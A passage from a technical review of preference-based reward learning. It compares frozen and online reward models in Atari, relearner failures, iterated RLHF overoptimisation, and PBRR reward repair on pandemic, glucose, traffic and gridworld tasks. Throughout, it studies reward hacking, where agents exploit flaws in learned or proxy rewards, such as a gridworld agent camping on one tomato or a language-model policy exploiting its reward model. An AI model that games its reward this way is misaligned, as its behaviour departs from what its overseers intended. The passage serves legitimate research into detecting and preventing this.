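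They concluded that human feedback generally needs to be intertwined with RL. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the early labels covered only unskilled behaviour and so differed from the later ones in content as well as timing. A fixed dataset that also included skilled play might have taught the agent to score.

### Freezing a finished reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the full training loop before stopping the feedback. They used nine Atari games and added expert demonstrations to the 2017 method, so the policy began by imitating a skilled player. The full schedule had 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. Every 100,000 steps, they refitted the reward model to labels drawn from the whole run so far.

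For each game, they then took the reward model from the most successful run with synthetic labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the online agents on any game, even though its reward model had already learned from thousands of labels and no longer changed during training. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the learned reward rose during training while the game score plummeted.

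Part of the problem was the timing of rewards within an episode. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game's reward over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps, and the two generally agreed better over the longer stretches. This makes sense because a label covers a whole 25-step clip and doesn't show which step earned the points. Suppose the reward model gives points for standing next to a key, just before the agent picks it up. In ordinary play, the agent stands there briefly once per key, so the total reward is about right. A new agent trained on this reward model can stand there indefinitely and keep collecting points.

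During online training, new feedback corrects such a loophole. Once the agent exploits it often, the behaviour appears in the clips, the annotator marks it as worse than the alternatives, and the next refit lowers its reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily during online training while the learned reward rose, especially when labels contained errors. But they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

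The test used one reward model per game, and all three failures were in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also so rare that many comparisons are ties between two clips with no reward, so the reward model has less to learn from. However, choosing the reward model from the best run should have made failure less likely.

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward and started a new agent in the same test, so the test doesn't show which change caused the failures.

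### Samplers and relearners

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about the frozen-reward test, which took up half a page of the Atari paper. McKinney and colleagues call the agent that trains during reward learning the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the segments for comparison. A relearner is a new, randomly initialized agent that trains on the final reward function after labelling has ended. A relearning failure occurs when the reward function worked for the sampler but doesn't teach the relearner to do the task.

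Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalized slightly for large actions. The method was close to PEBBLE without its exploration phase, and it chose pairs at random. Every run used 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained, from 1 million steps in total (20,000 between rounds of labelling) to 8 million (160,000 between rounds). They ran reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five relearners on each resulting reward function, for a total of 50 relearners per setting.

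With more training, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse. Judging these reward functions by the sampler's return, as most papers do, would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of labelled segments may explain this. With 8 million steps, the sampler became good early in the labelling schedule, so most comparisons were between two segments of fast running. With 1 million steps, the segments ranged from poor to good. A reward model fitted mostly to fast running may be accurate for fast running but badly wrong about a robot that can hardly move, and every relearner starts in that state. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not vary the mix of segments while holding the sampler's training fixed.

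If they are right, the gap in the data is the reverse of the one in Pong, where the labels covered only bad play, so the agent couldn't learn to win from the reward model. The labels here cover too little bad running to help an untrained agent improve. Some features that make the online loop efficient could widen this gap. QPA, for example, draws its queries from the last few trajectories because labels on old behaviour do little to improve the current policy. The 2017 Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run it no longer used any of the 500 comparisons of untrained behaviour. Keeping old labels doesn't fully solve the problem, though, since Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs and still saw three failures.

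The HalfCheetah pattern did not appear in a small gridworld with 100 cells, where McKinney and colleagues found that longer sampler training caused no significant increase in relearning failures. They suggest that in a task this simple, the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. In either case, a good sampler with a bad reward function is unlikely.

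### False rewards in places the sampler avoids

Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows a different way relearning can fail. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Reward learning used 2,500 comparisons, a tenth of them from random behaviour at the start. The researchers directly computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward to serve as the relearner, so it could not fail through bad luck in training.

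With a single reward network, the relearners were inconsistent over 20 runs. Some did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same in both conditions, so their performance alone gave no reason to use an ensemble.

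The samplers spent most of their time inside, so few labels covered the outside room. A neural network still assigns a reward to every cell there, and some of those rewards are high by accident. If one of them is higher than every reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go outside and stay on that cell.

Averaging several networks makes such accidents less extreme. Suppose the highest reward inside is 2, and a network's rewards for 200 outside cells are independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single network then has about a 99% chance of scoring at least one outside cell above 2. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to below 0.1%. Averaging helps less with real networks, because they train on overlapping labels and tend to make some of the same errors.

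McKinney and colleagues tested the ensemble only in this gridworld, and their HalfCheetah runs used a single network. An ensemble may help less in HalfCheetah if the main problem is a lack of labels on poor running, because averaging reduces random errors but can't add information about how an untrained agent should improve.

### A good policy and a good reward function

Online RLHF produces a policy and a reward function, and these experiments show that the policy can be good even when the reward function is not. The policy trained during online RLHF, called the sampler, learns from a series of reward functions, while a relearner is a new policy trained only on the last one.

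The series of reward models can work even when the last one doesn't. Suppose a robot can lie, stand, walk or run, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Early comparisons teach the reward model to prefer standing to lying, so the robot gets up. Later comparisons are mostly between walking and running, and the robot learns to run. Meanwhile, the learned reward for lying drifts up to 2.5 because few recent labels involve it. The sampler keeps running because running still has the highest reward. A relearner starts out lying down, where it gets 2.5 per step. Standing up would cut that to 1, so it may never discover that running earns 3.

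This reward function isn't a faulty proxy under the test that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, because its best policy is the right one. But it fails as a training signal because an ordinary learning algorithm can't easily reach that policy. If the reward for lying on the floor drifted up to 4 instead, the best policy would be wrong, and a retrained agent that stayed there would be hacking the reward.

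An experimenter can distinguish these failures by scoring the sampler and the relearner with the same frozen reward function. If the relearner has a higher learned return than the sampler but a lower true return, it has found a false reward. If both returns are lower, it has failed to optimize the reward function, perhaps because the rewards guide an untrained policy poorly. The rising learned reward and falling game score in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye point to false rewards, as do the failures in the two-room grid. McKinney and colleagues' explanation for HalfCheetah fits poor guidance better.

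None of this matters to a company that needs only one policy for the environment it trained in, since it can keep the sampler and throw the reward function away. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that the method is then at most a way to learn a policy from preferences, with the reward function as a training aid. Calling it reward learning suggests that the learned reward function captures the task. People who want a reward function often want to reuse it, for example to train a larger network or apply a better RL algorithm later.

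### More recent retraining tests

Relearning can also fail when the reward is learned from demonstrations instead of preference comparisons. Several recent retraining tests come from inverse reinforcement learning, which learns rewards this way. Many of its methods also train a policy alongside the reward, so they face a similar problem. *EvIL* (2024) reports that rewards from conventional methods consistently failed to produce optimal agents when used to train new ones from scratch, even in the environment that supplied the data.

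Newer methods in that field do better. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as code, then trains new agents on it with PPO. On several tasks, these agents matched agents trained on the true reward. The first version of the code occasionally gave too little guidance for agents to learn the right behaviour, and asking the language model to add intermediate rewards significantly improved the results. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward only at the final stage. It reports that agents trained on this reward achieved the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings. Its retraining tests covered maze and kitchen tasks. On two higher-dimensional tasks, it checked only whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones.

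For preference-based rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on PBRR's repaired rewards, with mostly good results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest test with language models. It used four rounds of labelling, reward fitting and policy training, with a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Each round collected preferences on the previous round's policy. Training then started from that policy, a blend of earlier ones, or the original fine-tuned model.

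Restarting from the original model in every round resembles a repeated retraining test, because a policy that did not produce the latest responses has to learn from the new reward model. This was the most robust choice, as policies improved over the rounds and the gap between learned and true scores narrowed. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model in the second round and could not recover. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

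Differences in setup could explain why this seems to conflict with the Atari results, where continued feedback rescued the sampler and the new agent failed. The language-model policies trained on a fixed reward model for 6,000 PPO steps between rounds, so they had time to go badly wrong before any correction arrived. By then their outputs had also become less varied, so further training had fewer different outputs to learn from. The restarted policies also had an advantage over the HalfCheetah relearners because they began as competent language models instead of random networks.

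Wolf and colleagues also varied which labels the reward model used. Pooling the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones, as the explanation for HalfCheetah would predict, but it also gave the reward model more data. When they mixed labels from all rounds but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the latest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having more labels rather than from including old behaviour. Even with pooled labels, gains shrank after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four.

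### Judging a method that claims to learn a reward

The reported returns for PEBBLE, RUNE, REED and QPA come from policies that trained alongside the reward model. They are evidence of how many labels each method needs to produce a good policy. Testing whether a method has learned a reusable reward function requires a separate experiment that freezes the final reward and trains new agents on it.

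One new agent is not enough, because RL results vary a lot between random seeds. The HalfCheetah design, with several reward-learning runs and several relearners for each, helps separate a bad reward function from an unlucky training run. A fair test also needs new agents trained on the ground-truth reward for the same number of steps. If those fail too, the problem is the task or the algorithm. Training some relearners for longer would show whether agents need more time to find an error in the reward function. The HalfCheetah relearners used the same algorithm, settings and environment as the samplers, so passing this test would not show that a reward function works with a different kind of agent.

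Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers avoid it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how closely a learned reward function's ranking of trajectories matches the true ranking. The paper argues that this is a strong measure of alignment when the set of trajectories is large and diverse. The comparison also uses every trajectory in the set, whereas retraining tests only the new policy's final behaviour.

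But that behaviour is what matters when someone optimizes the reward. Suppose a reward function ranks 1,000 trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It still orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but an agent trained on it would aim for the worst trajectory. The evaluation set may not contain the exploit, since an agent can find behaviour that nobody thought to include.

Measures that compare reward functions directly can also indicate a problem when retraining shows none. In the small gridworld, McKinney and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC, a metric that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. The distance grew after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did no worse. Rankings and distances are useful for rejecting poor reward functions with little compute before retraining on the rest.

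## How online RLHF compares with reward repair on simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared online RLHF with reward repair directly, running both on the same tasks with the same number of synthetic labels in four simulators. PBRR, the repair method, learned faster than the Online-RLHF baseline in three of them and about equally fast in the fourth, a traffic simulator. PBRR also starts with a proxy reward that the baseline lacks, so results from the other methods help show where its lead comes from.

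### The four tasks and their proxies

The pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks come from a benchmark that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published in 2022 to study faulty reward functions. The tomato gridworld is a simpler test that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged its tomatoes to make it harder.

| Task | What the agent decides | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Steps per episode | Labels per round |
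|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Which way to move | Rewards standing in the sprinkler | Learned to water only three of the nine tomatoes | 100 | 361 |
| Traffic | How autonomous cars accelerate | Rewards mean speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a few demonstrations from a model of human driving | 300 | 361 |
| Glucose | How much insulin to give every five minutes | Rewards low treatment costs instead of health | Imitates a few demonstrations from a standard controller | 5,760 | 1,521 |
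| Pandemic | Whether to raise, keep or lower the lockdown level | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates strategies that governments used | 192 | 6,241 |

Some of these proxies contain most of the ground truth. The pandemic proxy, for example, lacks only one term, according to the formulas in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Both reward functions subtract 0.1 for each step at the strictest lockdown level and 0.1 when 1% of the population is critically ill. The ground truth also penalizes tightening the rules by one level while fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead. If nobody is, the penalty is 10, equal to that for 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. An agent that optimizes the proxy never receives this penalty, and it keeps restrictions high even when infections are low.

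According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the two traffic reward functions also share terms for acceleration and the distance between cars, with the same weights, and differ only in whether the main term is speed or commute time. In the gridworld, both reward functions give a reward for the first visit to each tomato, and the proxy adds another at the sprinkler.

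The glucose proxy differs most from its ground truth. It counts the cost of insulin and of readings below 70 mg/dL, which can lead to a hospital visit, but assigns no cost to high glucose unless the patient dies. The ground truth measures health risk, which is lowest at about 139 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves away from that level in either direction. An agent can therefore save money by giving too little insulin. This proxy also violates the optimism assumption behind PBRR's loss, because it penalizes good treatment for its cost.

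### How the Online-RLHF baseline works

The 2017 loop trains one policy continuously while labels on short clips arrive. The Online-RLHF baseline works in rounds instead, and its labels compare whole episodes, or thirds of an episode in the glucose task. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for up to 200 episodes and put them in a pool with episodes from the reference policy.
2. Form every possible pair from the pool and compute the label that each of five reward models predicts.
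3. Label the pairs on which the five predictions vary most.
4. Reset the reward models to random weights and refit them to all the labels so far.
5. Train a new policy on the resulting reward function with PPO.

Before the first labels exist, the current policy has been trained on a random reward model. The reference policy's episodes give the baseline better behaviour to compare with the current policy's.

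The restart in step 5 is a large change from the 2017 loop, in which the policy keeps what it has learned. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, each new policy starts from the reference policy's weights. In the gridworld it starts from random weights, because agents that started from the reference policy did not hack the proxy there. The latest reward function therefore has to train a policy from the same starting point every time, as in the retraining tests by McKinney and colleagues. PBRR and the other repair methods also restart, but restarting may suit them better than online RLHF, because a person usually writes a proxy to guide an agent from the beginning.

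The baseline's query rule also works differently at this scale. A pool of 200 episodes contains 19,900 pairs. The baseline would label about 2% of them per round in the gridworld and traffic tasks but 31% in the pandemic task, where the rule can hardly be selective. Adding the reference episodes enlarges the pool and somewhat lowers these percentages.

Long episodes can also make the rule cruder. If returns over hundreds of steps differ by many points, each reward model predicts its label with near certainty. The variance then depends only on how the five models split: 0.24 for three against two, 0.16 for four against one and 0 if they agree. Many pairs would tie for the highest variance, and some of them would provide almost the same information. PBRR's batches are also repetitive, but every pair compares the current policy with the reference policy.

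### Results by task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first ran each method with three random seeds. They scaled the true returns so that the reference policy scores 0 and PPO trained on the ground-truth reward scores 1.

PBRR's lead was clearest early on. After two updates to the reward function, it was well ahead of every baseline in the gridworld, glucose and pandemic tasks. Two updates take 722 labels in the gridworld, 3,042 in the glucose task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. PBRR needed fewer preferences than the other methods, but that is still a lot for people to supply. The pandemic task's total is more than twice the number of labels in a 2017 Atari run.

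In traffic, PBRR and the Online-RLHF baseline performed equally well after two updates. The traffic error may be easy to find. Traffic is also the only task in which RRM became as label-efficient as PBRR when it used PBRR's loss. PBRR also needed only one round to repair a different traffic proxy that gave no reward for speed.

With the full label budgets, PBRR matched or beat every baseline in all four tasks, and its policies always did better than the reference policy. Some baselines eventually reached PBRR's level, but their returns oscillated or declined as labels accumulated in the gridworld, traffic and pandemic tasks, while PBRR's were much steadier. Steadiness matters outside a simulator because a designer who can't compute the true return has no easy way to tell a good round from a bad one, and may stop after a bad one.

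Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limited each run's score to between -1 and 1 before averaging, to make the curves readable. In the scaled plots, this makes methods that occasionally fail badly look better than they are, which puts PBRR at a disadvantage. For example, three runs with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and -5 average -1.07, but with the limits they average 0.27.

Three seeds are few for RL, so the newest version of the paper adds six more for each of the five methods that use labels. For each round, it averages the middle five of the nine scores and computes a 95% confidence interval. The extra runs cover fewer rounds than the original ones, except in the gridworld.

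PBRR was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round of every task except traffic. This is fairly weak evidence, since each task had several rounds in which it could happen. It is stronger evidence that no baseline was significantly better than PBRR in any round after labelling began, and that PBRR's average was at least as high as every baseline's in all four tasks from the second round on. The averages are less useful for judging stability because they leave out the two worst of nine runs, which hides occasional failures.

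### Why the baseline's performance rises and falls

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced the cause of one of the drops in the gridworld, where the agent's behavior is easy to see. After about 1,800 labels, or five rounds, the baseline had been trained on many pairs in which the preferred episode visited more tomato squares. It learned to give a reward every time the agent enters a tomato square. The ground truth rewards only the first visit to each tomato, since a tomato needs watering only once.

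The two rules agree on ordinary tours of the grid but favour very different policies. If the learned reward is 1 for every step on a tomato square, a tour that spends one step on each of the nine tomatoes earns 9, while an agent that walks to the nearest tomato and stays there for the rest of a 100-step episode can earn more than 90. The new policy did the latter, so it watered only one tomato.

The next round can correct the mistake, because the pool now contains episodes in which the agent stays on one tomato, and these are ranked below episodes in which it visits several. The reward function improves and the return recovers, until the next policy finds another rule that fits the labels but not the goal. Each correction takes a round of labels and a training run. Comparing two short clips, one of the agent waiting on a watered tomato and one of it watering another, would distinguish the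 two rules more directly, but the baseline uses labels only for whole episodes.

PBRR did not make this mistake in the experiments. Its loss function may have helped, but starting from the proxy reward made the mistake much less likely. The gridworld proxy already gives reward only once per tomato, so PBRR has to learn only that the sprinkler is worthless, while the baseline has to work out that rule from labels on complete episodes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the baseline learns similar faulty rules in the other three tasks, where a policy's behaviour is harder to interpret.

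### Stronger versions of the baseline

Later work on online RLHF found ways to use fewer labels, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried adding three of them to the baseline. One version adds episodes from PEBBLE's exploration phase to the pool. Another also adds the exploration bonus of Liang and colleagues, which falls to zero by the time half the labels have been collected. Neither of these versions matched PBRR's early performance in the gridworld, glucose or pandemic tasks. In traffic, the version with the bonus matched PBRR after one batch of labels.

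The third version combines PEBBLE's exploration with REED, the method of Metcalf and colleagues. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this version only in the gridworld, where it did worse than the plain baseline.

They attribute the weak results to the fact that visiting new states teaches little when most states are bad. Most ways of dosing insulin harm the patient, and knowing the different kinds of harm in detail isn't the same as knowing a good treatment. In the robot tasks that Lee, Liang, Metcalf and their colleagues used, varied movement is more likely to include something useful.

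PBRR has beaten a strengthened version of the 2017 method, with a different way of labelling, but these tests don't compare it with the best online RLHF that one could build today. None of the three versions tested uses PEBBLE's relabelling, since PPO keeps no old experience to relabel. The baseline also lacks the short clips of the 2017 method and the focus on recent behaviour that helped Hu and colleagues.

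### Which difference explains PBRR's lead

If someone already has a proxy, it is fair to let PBRR use it, since ignoring it would waste information. But a researcher also wants to know what the proxy and the method each contribute. In the table of evidence, "disputed pairs" are those on which the ensemble's predictions vary most.

| Method | Starting reward | Pairs labelled | Loss | Divergence penalty | Result compared with PBRR |
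|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR with ordinary loss | Proxy | Current against reference | Ordinary | No | Lower and less stable returns in all four tasks |
| RRM with PBRR's loss | Proxy | Disputed pairs | PBRR's | No | Less label-efficient, except in traffic |
| RRM + State-Constraint with PBRR's loss | Proxy | Current against reference | PBRR's | Yes | Less label-efficient, except in traffic |
| RRM | Proxy | Disputed pairs | Ordinary | No | Slower in gridworld, glucose and pandemic |
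| RRM + State-Constraint | Proxy | Current against reference | Ordinary | Yes | Slower in gridworld, glucose and pandemic |
| Online-State-Constraint | From scratch | Current against reference | Ordinary | Yes | Slower in gridworld, glucose and pandemic |
| Online-RLHF baseline | From scratch | Disputed pairs | Ordinary | No | Slower in gridworld, glucose and pandemic; level in traffic |
| Not run | From scratch | Current against reference | Ordinary | No | Unknown |

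RRM starts from the same proxy reward function but still did poorly, even with many labels, so having a proxy is not enough. In the gridworld, it kept comparing pairs of trajectories that both went to the sprinkler.

The first two rows show that PBRR needs both of its other parts. PBRR did worse in every task with the ordinary loss, and RRM with PBRR's loss matched PBRR only in traffic. The proxy's content matters too, since PBRR failed in the gridworld with a random proxy.

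The experiments don't include a version of online RLHF that learns a reward from scratch by comparing the current policy with the reference policy, without a penalty. Comparing this version with the Online-RLHF baseline would show the effect of changing the pairs, and comparing it with PBRR using the ordinary loss would show the effect of the proxy. Online-State-Constraint is similar, but its penalty also keeps the agent near a weak reference policy, so its results don't show how much the comparisons alone would help online RLHF.

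Keeping the tanh limit on its correction term may also have handicapped RRM. The limit allows a change of at most 1 per step, but the penalty missing from the pandemic proxy can reach 10 in a single step. Unless the rewards were on a smaller scale, RRM could not have reproduced that penalty, though a smaller one might have been enough to change the agent's behaviour. PBRR has no such limit, so "RRM with PBRR's loss" may differ from PBRR in more than how it chooses pairs.

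RRM may also have had less help from the reference policy than the Online-RLHF baseline did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their main text that RRM's pairs come from the current policy. Their appendix describes RRM as identical to the baseline apart from the correction term, which would put reference episodes in its pool too. Their account of the sprinkler failure fits the main text. If the main text is right, some of RRM's poor performance comes from this difference.

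Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PBRR's choice of pairs by having half of each batch compare two episodes from the current policy. This slowed early learning in the gridworld and pandemic tasks and lowered later returns in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, however, the mixed version eventually overtook standard PBRR. Comparisons with the reference policy are good for finding a large error quickly, but comparisons between two fairly good episodes may be more useful once that error is gone.

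### How the tuning affects the comparison

A new method can also look better because its developers tuned its settings more carefully. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched the same 48 combinations of learning rate, network size and other training settings for learning from scratch and for learning a correction. They chose the settings whose trained model predicted held-out labels best.

Both approaches had a tuning search of the same size, but the tuning data resembled PBRR's. The labels compared episodes from the reference policy with episodes from two other policies, one trained on the proxy and one on the ground truth. PBRR labels similar pairs at the start and end of a successful run. The Online-RLHF baseline mostly sees episodes from policies trained on its own half-learned rewards. The tuning data had no such episodes, so the chosen settings may not suit the baseline. Using a policy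 trained on the ground truth also gave both approaches information that a designer would not have in practice.

The methods with a divergence penalty received more help of this kind. For the gridworld, traffic and glucose tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried 28 combinations of penalty type and strength and kept the one with the highest true return over three seeds. For the pandemic task, they used the best setting from Laidlaw and colleagues. PBRR still beat State-Constrained-PPO, which is good evidence that a penalty alone can't make up for a bad proxy when the reference policy is weak.

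The evidence is less clear for the methods that combine a penalty with learning. The penalty strength was tuned to get the best result from the original proxy, and a penalty strong enough to contain a faulty reward may be too strong after labels have corrected it. In traffic, the chosen strength was the highest of the seven values tried for that type of penalty, so an even stronger one might have worked better for the proxy.

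The penalty may also have been less accurate than intended. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that the code by Laidlaw and colleagues trains its discriminator too little, so agents still visit states that the penalty should keep them out of. Training the discriminator longer improved worst-case returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built largely on the same code, so their penalized baselines may share the problem.

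One variant was meant to remove a built-in weakness of these baselines. It moves the anchor after each round to the policy from the previous round, so that the agent can gradually move away from the original reference policy. This did not substantially improve the results, and PBRR remained ahead in every task.

All the methods used shorter PPO runs than Laidlaw and colleagues did, because every round requires training a new policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked that the shorter runs still led to reward hacking when trained on the proxy reward and reached nearly the best known return when trained on the ground-truth reward. The check doesn't cover reward functions learned from comparisons, which may be harder to optimize than either of these.

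### Where PBRR's advantage weakens

Reward repair is most clearly limited when the proxy contains no useful information, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch in that case. Their test with a random network supports this advice only indirectly, since it compares PBRR with a random proxy to PBRR with the usual one, and only in the gridworld. We still don't know how bad a proxy has to be before online RLHF becomes the better choice, which is probably the question a designer most needs answered.

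Proxies that underrate good behaviour are less of a problem than one might expect from PBRR's loss. With such a proxy in the gridworld, PBRR still beat the other repair methods. In the pandemic task with the reduced penalty for critical cases, it needed fewer labels than learning from scratch. However, these altered proxies were close to the ground truth, and the traffic and pandemic versions each differed from it in only one part.

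PBRR also kept its lead when the reference policy was randomly initialized. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy's coverage of different behaviour matters more than its return, and that a random policy may often be good enough. A designer may therefore not need demonstrations for the comparisons, which makes the method easier to use. But in three of the tasks, new policies normally start from the weights of the behaviour-cloned reference policy, so demonstrations can help there too. Using a random policy only for the comparisons would not remove that benefit.

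To test for relearning failure, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained newly initialized policies with different seeds on PBRR's final reward functions. The new policies reached nearly the best return in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. When the researchers continued training past the number of steps that PBRR had used in each round, returns stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the glucose task, exposing a weakness in its repaired reward.

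The glucose reward therefore still contained errors that a policy could find with more training. This fits how PBRR collects labels, because its comparisons only show behaviour that a policy can learn in one round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is practical for making another copy of the same agent, but less helpful for reusing the reward with a better algorithm, since a more efficient learner might find the errors sooner. The test covered only PBRR's rewards, so it doesn't show whether the baseline's rewards withstand longer training better.

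### Later work on the same tasks

Three papers from 2026 use parts of this benchmark, but none runs the Online-RLHF baseline, so the head-to-head result still comes only from the paper that introduced PBRR. The later papers do help in judging how good the proxies and the scores are.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses all four tasks and a language-model task, but keeps the proxy and collects no new labels, so its method is an alternative to State-Constrained-PPO rather than to online RLHF. It chooses the penalty's strength by the worst-case return, which is more realistic than using the true return. A similar choice in the PBRR experiments would have made the penalized baselines more realistic, and probably weaker.

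PBRR and online RLHF both need to train and run a policy before each batch of labels. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* avoids this with its method, EARS, which never runs the agent. Two language models, acting as a stakeholder and a facilitator, first together produce a short list of measurable features, such as the share of people who are critically ill. EARS then invents pairs of episodes by picking a total for each feature, gets a label for which episode is better, and learns a weight for each feature. The episodes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

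The paper tests EARS on the pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks. EARS needed far fewer synthetic labels than offline preference learning on real episodes did. But that baseline was weak, because its network takes the concatenated features of every step in an episode as a single input, which in the glucose task means 5,760 sets of features. The paper also trains no policies on its rewards, so its results can't be compared with PBRR's returns.

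Its tests of language models are more relevant to reward repair. In one, a language model read the ground-truth code for the glucose task and wrote a detailed description of the health objective. Another language model then wrote a reward function from that description. The rank correlation with the ground truth averaged only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. EARS reached 0.84 when a language model with the same description labelled the pairs EARS had invented. A reward function written by a language model may therefore still be a faulty proxy that needs repair. A reward function from EARS might be a better starting point for PBRR, but nobody has reported combining the two.

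*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026), the third paper, bears on the top of the scale. It introduces PromptPO, which replaces the RL algorithm with a language model. The model is given a description of the task and the reward function's code. It writes ten candidate policies as short programs, then sees the best one and its results before the next attempt. In the glucose and traffic tasks, the resulting rule-based policies earned substantially higher returns than PPO reached within its training budget. In the pandemic task, PromptPO needed less than a sixtieth as much experience as PPO.

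A score of 1 in the PBRR experiments therefore matches what PPO achieved when it trained on the ground truth. A method that scores close to 1 has learned a reward that works about as well as the ground truth for PPO, but the resulting treatment or traffic flow may still be well short of the best possible. Switching to PromptPO would not be a simple way to raise the scores, because it relies on reading the reward function as code. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that it would work poorly with a neural network reward, and both the Online-RLHF baseline's reward and PBRR's correction term are neural networks.

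## Online and offline feedback in language models

In online RLHF for language models, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing them is easier than comparing two Atari clips that start from different situations, and an extra response takes few resources to produce. Zhao and colleagues describe a finer-grained view in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, although the label still covers the whole response.

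The starting policy is also much better than an untrained robot's. A pretrained language model can already write a passable summary, so even the first comparisons are informative. Developers usually try to preserve this ability with a divergence penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's responses. It subtracted a penalty from each response's reward, equal to $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. For news summaries $\beta$ was 0.1, so a response 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.69 standard deviations of reward. The penalty also keeps the text coherent when annotators judge only its style.

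RL algorithms often have a second limit, which clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the current one. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, by He, Qu and colleagues, describes the penalty as a way to reduce reward hacking and the clipping as a way to keep training stable.

The penalty also makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under the penalty gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

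$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. This is the loss that DPO minimizes on a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current model writes both responses during training and an annotator or a scoring model picks the winner. Many experiments with online DPO use a fixed scorer, so they test the value of new responses but not of new human labels.

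### Live labelling and the move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline labels using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Annotators chose the best of four responses, which gave more information for each prompt they read. In the offline runs, they judged only the starting model's text. In the online runs, they kept judging the current policy's text over 2 million training episodes, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times. Three-quarters of the labels collected during training came in the first half. Unlike the 2017 loop, the online loop paused the policy's training whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

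With 5,000 labels, online and offline training did about equally well at making text more positive or more descriptive. Annotators preferred the online model's text 50% of the time in the first task and 52% in the second. Online training did better at summarization. With 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the online model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Labels beyond 5,000 did not help on the style tasks, which Ziegler and colleagues suggest may need very little data.

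The summarization results are weak evidence because runs with human annotators were too expensive to repeat. On the Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels also lost to one with 30,000, winning only 40% of the time. More labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so variation between training runs can probably produce gaps nearly as large as the one between online and offline.

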